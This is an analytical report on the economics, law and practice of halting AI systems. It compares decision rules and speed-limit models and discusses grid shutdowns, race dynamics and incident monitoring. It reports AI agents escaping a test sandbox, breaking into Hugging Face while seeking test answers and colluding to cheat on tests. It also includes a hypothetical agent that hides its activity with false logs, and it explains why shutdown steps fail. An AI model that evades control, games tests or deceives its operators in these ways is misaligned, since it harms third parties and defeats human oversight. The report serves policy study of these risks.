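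Suppose officials in the worked example will accept an expected loss of up to 10 units. Never halting keeps the expected loss within this limit at any risk up to 1%, continuing with a test up to 1.5%, the full halt up to 2.5%, and suspension up to 2.8%. Suspension is therefore the most robust. But if officials will accept a loss of up to 20 units, the full halt qualifies up to 7.5% and suspension only up to 6.4%, so they should order the full halt. The choice of action can therefore depend on the acceptable loss, which the rule does not determine.

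Mogensen and Thorstad defend the approach by comparing it to an election in which each believable probability has a vote. Under an older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, each vote goes only to the option that is best at that probability. Suppose every tenfold step in risk, from 0.01% to 0.1% and so on, has the same number of votes. Never halting then gets 38%, suspension 31%, continuing with a test 16% and the full halt 15%. Suspension would beat never halting by 52% to 48% if they were the only two options, but never halting wins because the other three split the vote. If each vote instead goes to every option that is acceptable at that probability, similar options no longer take votes from one another.

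They also prefer a fixed standard to one based on regret, because regret depends on which other options are on the list. With a range of 0.01% to 9.5%, minimax regret selects suspension, whose largest regret is 4.85 units, compared with 4.92 for the next-best option. If a new law required officials to at least test the systems, never halting would no longer be an option. The full halt's largest regret would then drop to 4.46, and minimax regret would select it instead, even though never halting would not have been chosen anyway.

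A fixed standard also fits the ordinary meaning of catastrophe. If the Earth became uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it, and so nobody had anything to regret. Mogensen and Thorstad think other voting methods, with no standard of acceptability, might be better.

### A speed limit for new technology

Two economic models from 2026 apply robust reasoning to limiting how fast companies develop or spread AI, not to stopping systems that people already use.

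In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) begin with a regulator who knows less about a technology than the company developing it. The company can learn about dangers by scaling the technology up, which nobody can reverse, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. It cares more about success and less about failure than society does, because it keeps much of the profit and bears only part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, when it will learn it, or exactly how far its interests differ from the public's.

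Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. The company chooses freely up to the cap and pays no tax. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. They prove that no other scheme of taxes and limits has a better worst case across everything the company might learn and every degree of bias they allow.

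The proof has two parts. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than controlling the technology directly, so no scheme can guarantee a better result. If the company knows more, the result is never worse than under direct control. A company that is more eager than society to continue will slow down only if its private news is bad enough, and in that case society also gains from slowing down.

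A tax is less safe than a hard cap. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the worst case under a steady tax is a long run without a disaster. Each month that passes safely makes the company just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same evidence would stop. The possible loss is therefore unlimited under the tax, which a hard cap prevents.

The adaptive speed limit is also the only robust scheme that the regulator will always want to keep, at least when the technology advances in a finite number of steps. Other schemes can fail because the company slows down or speeds up to influence future rules, new evidence rules out the possibilities that justified a rule, or the regulator loses the incentive to carry out a threat once the technology has advanced.

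Two assumptions limit what this means for a halt. First, the regulator and the company start with the same single probability that the technology is harmful, so the guarantee protects against surprises in what companies learn but not against a wrong estimate of the danger. Second, the technology can never go backward in the model, so a cap can pause AI development at its present level but cannot remove a system from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. Writing in early June, before most of the summer's rogue AI incidents, they thought policy action might still be some distance away.

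### The AI Futures Project's pacing options

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026 after about a week's work. The paper contains four tentative proposals for slowing American companies. The simplest is a temporary development pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. This might also make existing systems faster.

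The next option would let development continue slowly. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Publication makes the rule easier to enforce. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but companies have little reason to mislabel that work if they must share the results with competitors. Alternatively, companies could be allowed to automate their own research only with models at least nine months old.

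The group would prefer a cap on risk, if governments could carry it out well. Independent assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate the danger it was creating, and the government might require each company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. That figure comes from an example in which the group supposes that AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes the cap could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Spread over three companies, the remaining risk is roughly 1% each per month.

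The AI Futures Project calls this threshold enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The project also acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

### Gan's risk ceiling and deadline

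Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay when nobody knows how well safety research works. In this model a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a month, is

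*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*)

*F* is how capable the best model is. The *h* term is the danger of having such a model at all, and the *k* term is the danger of moving to a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

The cap is a hazard of about 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Without safety research, the final model's hazard merely from existing would be 57 times the cap, so it would have to be halved nearly six times. If all computing power went to safety research, and that research was as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. Development may last 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of allowed delay. If safety research is less than 57%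 as productive as assumed, the halvings would take longer than that, and no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research. After that it follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, exactly a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the laboratory has four times as much and needs only 12.5% of it for that path, instead of 50%. The other 87.5% still goes to safety research.

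The policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it works, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they get no services for the first 30 months because the policy leaves no computing power for them until development is complete. The five-year loss is small only because services improve so quickly that most of their value comes later. For a hospital, the policy would be as disruptive as a 30-month halt, while the most dangerous models kept running inside the laboratory.

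Better knowledge of how well safety research works would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promise. If officials were sure that the research was at least as productive as assumed, the first phase would need to last only 7.5 months and the five-year loss would be 4.1%. Customers would also get some service back when development resumed.

Fixing how companies divide their computing power makes development dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, requiring minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would exist for longer before development was complete. Under a cap on hazard, the delay varies instead. A version that slows development just enough to stay under the cap would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by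 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

These figures depend on guesses. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75%, the 40%, the three companies and the year's lead from the AI Futures Project, and says that they are judgements, not estimates. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research at the value that makes a year's pause reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Using a lower figure would not change the 57% or the 69%, but only because Gan lowers the cap in proportion. The policy also relies on lessons from early models remaining useful for later ones. If half that knowledge were lost, the policy would require higher productivity than Gan assumes.

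A monthly cap also protects less than it may appear to. If the hazard stayed exactly at this cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The policy's overall risk is much lower because its hazard is below the cap most of the time.

### The case for returning to expected utility

Economists who favour using a single probability argue that robust rules can lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose officials in the worked example agree on a range of 0.01% to 8%. Under minimax regret they choose suspension, which has a largest regret of 3.6 units against 4.9 for the full halt, because a clear test will let them restart after a month. The test comes back clear, and the range shrinks to between 0.001% and 0.96%. Finishing the 90 days would now cost another 3.33 units. The largest regret is 4.3 units for restarting and 3.3 for finishing the halt, so under the same rule officials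 finish it. They would also have finished it after a warning, so whatever the test shows, they end up with the full halt they had rejected.

An official who minimises expected loss using a single probability, and updates it correctly, would follow the original plan. Supporters of minimax regret can reply that officials should bind themselves to the plan in advance, perhaps by law. That may work for one month and one test, but a real emergency would produce evidence that nobody had planned for.

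Minimax regret and maxmin expected utility also ignore most of the evidence inside the range. If 99 models put the risk near 1% and one puts it at 10%, both rules select the full halt, just as they would if half the models said 10%. At a 1% risk, that choice has an expected loss 2.2 units higher than suspension. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar complaint about maxmin expected utility, which in their view gives extreme probabilities too much power. (How much weight the 99 should get is a separate problem, about combining expert estimates.)

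Robust satisficing and robust decision making avoid this by counting how many futures or probabilities favour each option, but analysts must decide which ones to count. Suppose they accept a regret of 2 units or less and test 1,000 risks between 0.01% and 10%. They could space these risks evenly, or by equal ratios so that each tenfold range contains a third of them.

| Choice | Share of cases with acceptable regret, even spacing | Share with acceptable regret, equal ratios |
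| --- | --- | --- |
| Never halt | 5% | 58% |
| Continue, test, halt after a warning | 10% | 66% |
| Suspend, test, restart if the result is clear | 60% | 93% |
| Full halt now | 88% | 31% |

Spacing the cases evenly puts 90% of them above a 1% risk, while spacing them by equal ratios puts only a third there. By choosing a spacing, the analysts have in effect chosen a probability distribution without defending it. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an answer for rules that count probabilities. If the evidence supports no particular probability, then none of those in the range is the true one, and counting them doesn't measure how likely each is to be true. They concede that this answer doesn't work for rules that count possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

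Someone who uses a single best guess must make the same judgement, usually less visibly. Analysts who use robust decision making can at least try both spacings and see which conclusions hold under both. Here, stopping the systems at once is the better choice under either spacing, and only the choice between a month's suspension and the full 90 days depends on the spacing.

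## Which can be reversed: the halt or the spread of AI

The rules that favour an early halt assume that a halt is easier to reverse than the spread of AI. But an order to halt keeps the choice open only if people can carry it out. A halt may also be hard to reverse, because it never ends or because a rival uses the time to take a lasting lead.

### Cutting the power

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a group led by Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, examined whether American authorities could act on the common suggestion to unplug a dangerous AI system. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a system's electricity fast enough (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026).

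Their scenario concerns a single AI agent. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates so many login credentials that nobody has a full list. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

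Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and does the most collateral damage.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
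| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

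They identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines the agent is using, backup power at the data centre, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

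The legal obstacle matters most when the evidence is weak. Colgan and colleagues exclude from their analysis a civilisational emergency, in which they think people might quickly disregard the law. But an official acting on a 1% risk would find it much harder to justify ignoring the law, and several of the rules recommend stopping the systems at that level of risk.

Suppose officials in the worked example need ten days to obtain and carry out an order. The chance that a halt works falls from 80% to about 67% in that time, and the expected loss from suspending the systems for a test rises from 4.83 to 6.03 units. Legal powers that saved the ten days would therefore be worth 1.2 units.

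The House bill would help with the third step by requiring developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. In the Brown scenario, however, the developer has no such control, and the mid-sized firm probably earns too little for the bill to cover it. Companies are also improving the earlier steps. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. Automatic shutdowns would save time, but only on machines that OpenAI can reach.

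### Data centres that run without the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, where more than 200 data centres are clustered, has had several such incidents. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line, Power Magazine reports. Sixty data centres dropped off the grid at once and switched to their own generators, according to C3NewsMag's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators*.

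The regional grid operator, PJM, put the sudden drop in demand at about 1,500 megawatts. A similar drop followed on February 17, 2025, and a larger one on July 22, 2026. In these cases, safety equipment at the data centres disconnected the centres to protect their chips from voltage changes.

Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* reports, from state records, that data centres used backup power for several days after a fire at a Virginia substation in the summer of 2025. Officials could try to block fuel deliveries, but they would need legal authority to do that too, and the systems would keep running until the tanks were empty.

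Some data centres would stop at once if a utility cut their power. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes a very large one with no backup generators or batteries. Others may never connect to the grid. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) cites figures showing that by October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres. Many of those plants may never open, but a utility could not cut power to the data centres supplied by the ones that do.

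The American government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them to prevent blackouts rather than to halt AI. In *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, Combs (2026) reported that an October 2026 order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup supplies. Under that order, a data centre would leave the grid but could keep computing.

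The Virginia incidents also point to a danger in halting AI everywhere at once. When demand drops suddenly, the grid has too much electricity, and operators have to act within minutes to keep it stable. NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, warned operators about this in its *Incident Review*. If every large data centre stopped answering requests at the same time, demand could fall by much more than 1,500 megawatts. A well-planned halt would warn grid operators first and shut the machines down in stages, which would take a little longer but avoid causing a blackout during the emergency.

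### What a late halt can still stop

Running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that can run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that can train one. They accept that shutting off machines would probably not stop an agent that can move to new ones faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

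The number of copies matters even if officials are very good at finding them. Suppose one surviving copy is enough to cause the catastrophe, and officials have an independent 99% chance of stopping the system at each site. Their chance of stopping it at all *n* sites is 0.99^*n*, which is about 80% for 22 sites and 40% for 91. The fall from 80% to 40% in a month in the worked example could therefore come from a system spreading to about 70 more sites.

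If the risk is 1%, suspending the systems for a test is better than never halting as long as a completed halt has at least a 23% chance of working. If each site has the same 99% success rate, that chance falls below 23% at roughly 150 sites.

Officials could respond to a widely spread system with more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. The first two would also harm people who had nothing to do with AI. In the worked example, even after a warning from the test, a late halt is worthwhile only if the resulting loss is less than about 33 units, or a third of a year's world output. A long internet shutdown could cause a greater loss than that.

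Dependence makes a halt more damaging, and copying makes it less likely to succeed. These two effects multiply. If over some years the damage from a halt rose from 5 to 15 units and its chance of success fell from 80% to 20%, the halt threshold would rise from 0.625% to 7.5%. Officials would then have to consider the catastrophe twelve times as likely before halting the systems, even though it would be just as bad.

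Dependence can also make people unwilling to use a power they have. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* draws this lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The comparison is loose because that dispute was about a person, but a halt would threaten the income of far more people.

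People can reverse their dependence on AI by retraining staff and restoring manual procedures, though this is slow and expensive. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, however, no one can reliably recall them. The case for halting early is therefore strongest for a system whose weights are still in a few known places. Halting early preserves less when anyone can already download the model, because the chance to contain its weights has passed.

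### How four earlier stops ended

Governments and scientists have halted other technologies because of danger, and most of those halts ended. The four examples below differ greatly in scale and purpose.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | How it ended | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Scientists' worries, before any accident | About 7 months | A conference agreed on safety rules | Small |
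| Flights over much of Europe, 2010 | Ash from an Icelandic volcano | About 6 days | Regulators set a safe level of ash | About $1.7 billion in lost airline revenue |
| Boeing 737 MAX, from 2019 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | 20 months in the US, almost 4 years in China | Regulators approved new software and pilot training | Roughly $20 billion for Boeing, plus lost business |
| Eight German reactors, 2011 | The Fukushima accident in Japan | Meant to be 3 months, became permanent | It never did | About $12 billion a year in the first years of the wider phase-out |

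The DNA moratorium comes closest to a development pause. Biologists had learned to combine genes from different organisms, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone complied. The request was narrow, covering work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, scientists agreed on precautions that allowed most of the work to resume.

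In each of the three stops that ended, experts faced a question they could answer. In 2010 they had to find out how much ash a jet engine could tolerate, and airlines flew test flights during the stop. For the 737 MAX, engineers had to show that a flight-control system would no longer push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Biologists had to agree on methods for keeping modified organisms inside the laboratory.

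Germany faced the broader question of whether the public would accept nuclear power at all, which a safety inspection could not settle. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors offline for three months, and parliament then voted to close every reactor. The last three shut in April 2023. Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 annual deaths caused by air pollution.

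The German order also complicates the Brown finding about the law. A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the state had unlawfully shut the Biblis power station, but its owner, RWE, had already complied, and the reactors never restarted. An order can work without a sound legal basis if the company obeys first and sues afterwards, though an AI agent, or a firm under its influence, might not obey.

We can't estimate the probability that a halt becomes permanent from four chosen cases, but even a small probability matters. If a permanent halt meant a loss of 100 units, a 2.4% chance of permanence would be an expected loss of 2.4 units, the largest restart loss that a suspension can justify in the worked example. Officials could reduce the chance by writing an expiry date into the order, so that keeping the systems off requires a new decision. They could also state in advance what result would let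 the systems restart.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A grounded aircraft stays where it is and can't be copied, so airlines and regulators knew exactly what they had stopped. Travellers could take another plane or a train, and Germany could burn coal or import power, whereas a halt across the economy would also stop most of the systems that might replace the suspect ones. Nobody has a test for AI that experts trust as much as an engine test. The 5 units in the worked example are also more than 250 times what the grounding cost Boeing, so the easy return of flights in 2010 is little evidence of how smoothly a whole economy would restart.

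### Losing the lead to a rival

Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2019 and stayed ahead in the years that followed, even after Boeing's grounded aircraft returned to service. The grounding was only part of the reason, since the pandemic and other faults at Boeing also contributed. Still, a halt can end on schedule and leave a lasting change in who is ahead.

That change could come quickly for AI. AI companies use their own models for much of their research, so a halt that covered those models would also slow development. At worst, a 90-day halt would use up a quarter of the one-year American lead over China that the AI Futures Project assumes.

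How much a lost lead matters depends on whose losses officials count. If one country's companies lose sales to another's, the first country is worse off, but the world as a whole may lose little. Everyone loses if the new leader is less careful or uses its position to dominate others. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will therefore find halting alone much less attractive than a joint halt, even if it fully believes in the danger. In the worked example, the lost lead and the other lasting losses from a suspension must together total no more than 2.4 units.

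### Tan's model of a race

The economist David Tan argues that rivalry can eliminate the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all human intellectual work. The model concerns a first deployment, so it does not directly cover halting systems already in use.

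Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss that each country suffers if it isn't, and *I* the cost of deploying it. *S* is the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second. Then

payoff from deploying first = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

payoff from coming second = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. It therefore drops out when a country compares them, and deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than

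*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

A country that looked only at whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait until *V* was greater than

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In that range, a country deploys AGI even though it expects a loss from doing so, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first.

Suppose the winner takes everything, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1, and each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. (These numbers are separate from the worked example.) Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth more than 26.25, but each country will race once it is worth more than 1.25. At a value of 10, the country that deploys first has an expected loss of 13, and the other has an expected loss of 20. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the losses are 193 and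 200. Going first is better by 7 in both cases, so the larger catastrophe doesn't deter either country and only widens the suicide region, the range of values at which countries race even though deployment isn't worthwhile in itself.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race to deploy AGI if each country thinks its own system is safer. If a country puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 10, and the country would deploy AGI even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this perceived benefit the saviour premium.

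The results rest on strong assumptions. The two countries are identical and risk-neutral. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. Safety improves only with research time, at the same fixed rate for both. The race is already under way, so each country assumes the other will deploy if it doesn't. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves it to later work to calculate the value of the option to wait. The model therefore shows why a country would rather deploy first than second, but it does not measure what both would gain by waiting.

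That gain could be large, since in the numerical example both countries would avoid an expected loss of at least 13 if neither deployed. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would last, because each side would still want to go first, and proposes changing the payoffs instead. The second country would have to receive about 49% of the value in this example, or the first would have to put up collateral worth twice its own loss from a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum for a global disaster, though a smaller sum would still discourage deployment somewhat. Inspections would help while a rival was far behind, since the leader could safely take its time, but near the end they might prompt the losing country to rush.

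Other models leave more room for restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study countries that can still choose whether to race. In Tan's summary, they find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* likewise finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the race to an expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to become more resilient, which in Tan's terms would make coming second less disastrous.

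Tan's result depends most on the assumption that holding back does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, which in the halt formula means that a halt has no chance of working. If a country's restraint made the catastrophe even slightly less likely, for instance because its rival also slowed down, *D* would matter again. In the example with a catastrophe of 1,000, going first is better by 7, but restraint that cut the risk by one percentage point would be worth 10, so the country should wait.

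## Whether warning signs would come in time

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence arrives while a halt would still work. In the worked example, the test finishes on schedule and officials act on the result at once. The loss-of-control incidents of 2026, in which AI systems acted against their operators' intentions, give some idea of how long those steps take in practice.

### The Hugging Face incident

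In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. They got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the dates of the main events.

| Date | What happened | Days since agents got out |
| --- | --- | --- |
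| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet | 0 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 3–5 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | 8 |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents | 11 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links them to Hugging Face and stops the test | 12 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 13 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 17 |

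Hugging Face found and stopped the agents on its own machines before OpenAI knew they were there. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. A government that relied on developers to report incidents would have learned of this one at least four days later than if Hugging Face had reported it.

OpenAI stopped the test the same day it made the connection. This is some support for waiting, since it shows that a company can act quickly on a warning it believes. But the main model was a research prototype that no customer used, and OpenAI's products kept running. Stopping everything still took time. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The next day it shut down one more version from the same family.

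In the worked example, the chance that a halt works falls by about 1.3 percentage points a day. A delay of 12 days, the time between the agents reaching the internet and the end of the test, would reduce that chance from 80% to 64%. If the danger is real, that adds 160 units to the expected loss.

### The warnings in May and June

The 12 days do not include what OpenAI's staff had seen before July. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that in the spring a group of models began colluding to cheat on tests, and staff did not notice for weeks. OpenAI's report, which probably covers the same episode, dates the first messages between agents to mid-May. An internal team saw some of this activity, and some unauthorised internet access, around May 26.

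On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs. It resumed the tests on July 7, a day before the agents reached the internet. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

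| Warning | Days until OpenAI stopped the test for good |
| --- | --- |
| Team sees the agents' activity, about May 26 | 55 |
| Alert on June 27 | 23 |
| Alert on July 5 | 15 |
| Alert on July 19 | 1 |

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. So the evidence came in time to prevent the break-in, but nobody stopped the tests in response. For a decision-maker who plans to wait, the chance that a test detects a real danger therefore matters less than the chance that it does so and somebody with the authority to act believes the result.

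These mistakes look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. Nobody has published how many similar alerts were false alarms, and the number may be large. No company could stop work for every episode of unexpected behaviour. Parekh's late-September newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of such episodes.

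### What happened after the warning

Gans's case for learning from use depends on smaller failures coming before a catastrophe. Smaller failures did occur in 2026, and AI companies responded to them. OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and by late September had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during testing.

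In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported an incident of its own, in which its agents took sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk tests and tightened its controls, and by October 1 it could resume most of the work. The pause was far narrower than a halt across an economy, but it ended once AISI had made the changes it promised.

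Experts disagreed about how worrying the Hugging Face incident was. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares calling it a "warning shot" and a reason not to make models smarter. Other experts saw it as part of the trial and error of cybersecurity work and no cause for panic. Some pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, so the outcome should not have been very surprising.

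Both readings are consistent with the facts. Suppose two officials start with the 1% risk in the worked example. One thinks that such an incident is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and should now put the risk at 8.3%. The other thinks that a test with the safeguards off would have produced the incident anyway, and should stay at 1%. After a month of delay the halt threshold is 1.25%, so only the first official should order a halt. Officials who wait for a warning therefore need to agree beforehand on what it would mean.

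### The Loss of Control Observatory

An ongoing count of incidents might be more informative than a single dramatic incident. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method, which is to search X for posts in which users share screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. The later figures below come from *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

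| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The observatory had counted 1,664 incidents by August 9. Most did no significant harm, though The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that a growing share showed more severe signs of deception.

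The rise in incidents over the first winter is hard to explain by publicity alone. Incidents increased 4.9-fold, while posts that seemed to report such behaviour increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general increased 1.3-fold. But the count does not measure how many people were using AI agents, and if use grew several-fold, incidents could have multiplied without any system becoming less reliable.

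The individual reports are also weak evidence. An AI model scored them on a scale up to 9, and an incident needed at least 5 to be counted. Of the 698 incidents in the first five months, 516 scored exactly 5, which can mean that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report's credibility was in some doubt. One scored 8 and none scored 9. On a sample of 52 posts, the model agreed with the two human reviewers' joint score slightly more closely than the reviewers had agreed with each other. The scoring is therefore reasonably consistent, but that doesn't show that a screenshot is genuine.

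The bigger problem for timing is that the count excludes experiments and depends on users posting what they see, so it was unlikely to pick up events inside OpenAI's test environment. In June the daily rate was about half what it had been in late winter. An official watching only this number would have felt reassured during the weeks when OpenAI's agents were compromising its internal systems. The July increase is also hard to interpret, because news of the Hugging Face incident may have prompted more people to post.

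The method has an advantage in speed, because posts can be available within minutes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that an emergency response may need information within hours, but conventional incident databases can take days to months to add a report, and European law allows 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. Still, the count is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for deciding whether to halt. The observatory calls for companies to disclose serious incidents and for governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily.

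### How far oversight can be relied on

Company monitoring and expert testing should give better evidence than public posts. AISI reported on both in December 2026. Its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering safeguards or human review, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that make such monitoring possible and found many weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

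If models become harder to monitor faster than engineers improve their methods, next year's evidence could be worse than today's. This undermines one of the usual arguments for waiting, that tests will improve in the meantime. Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

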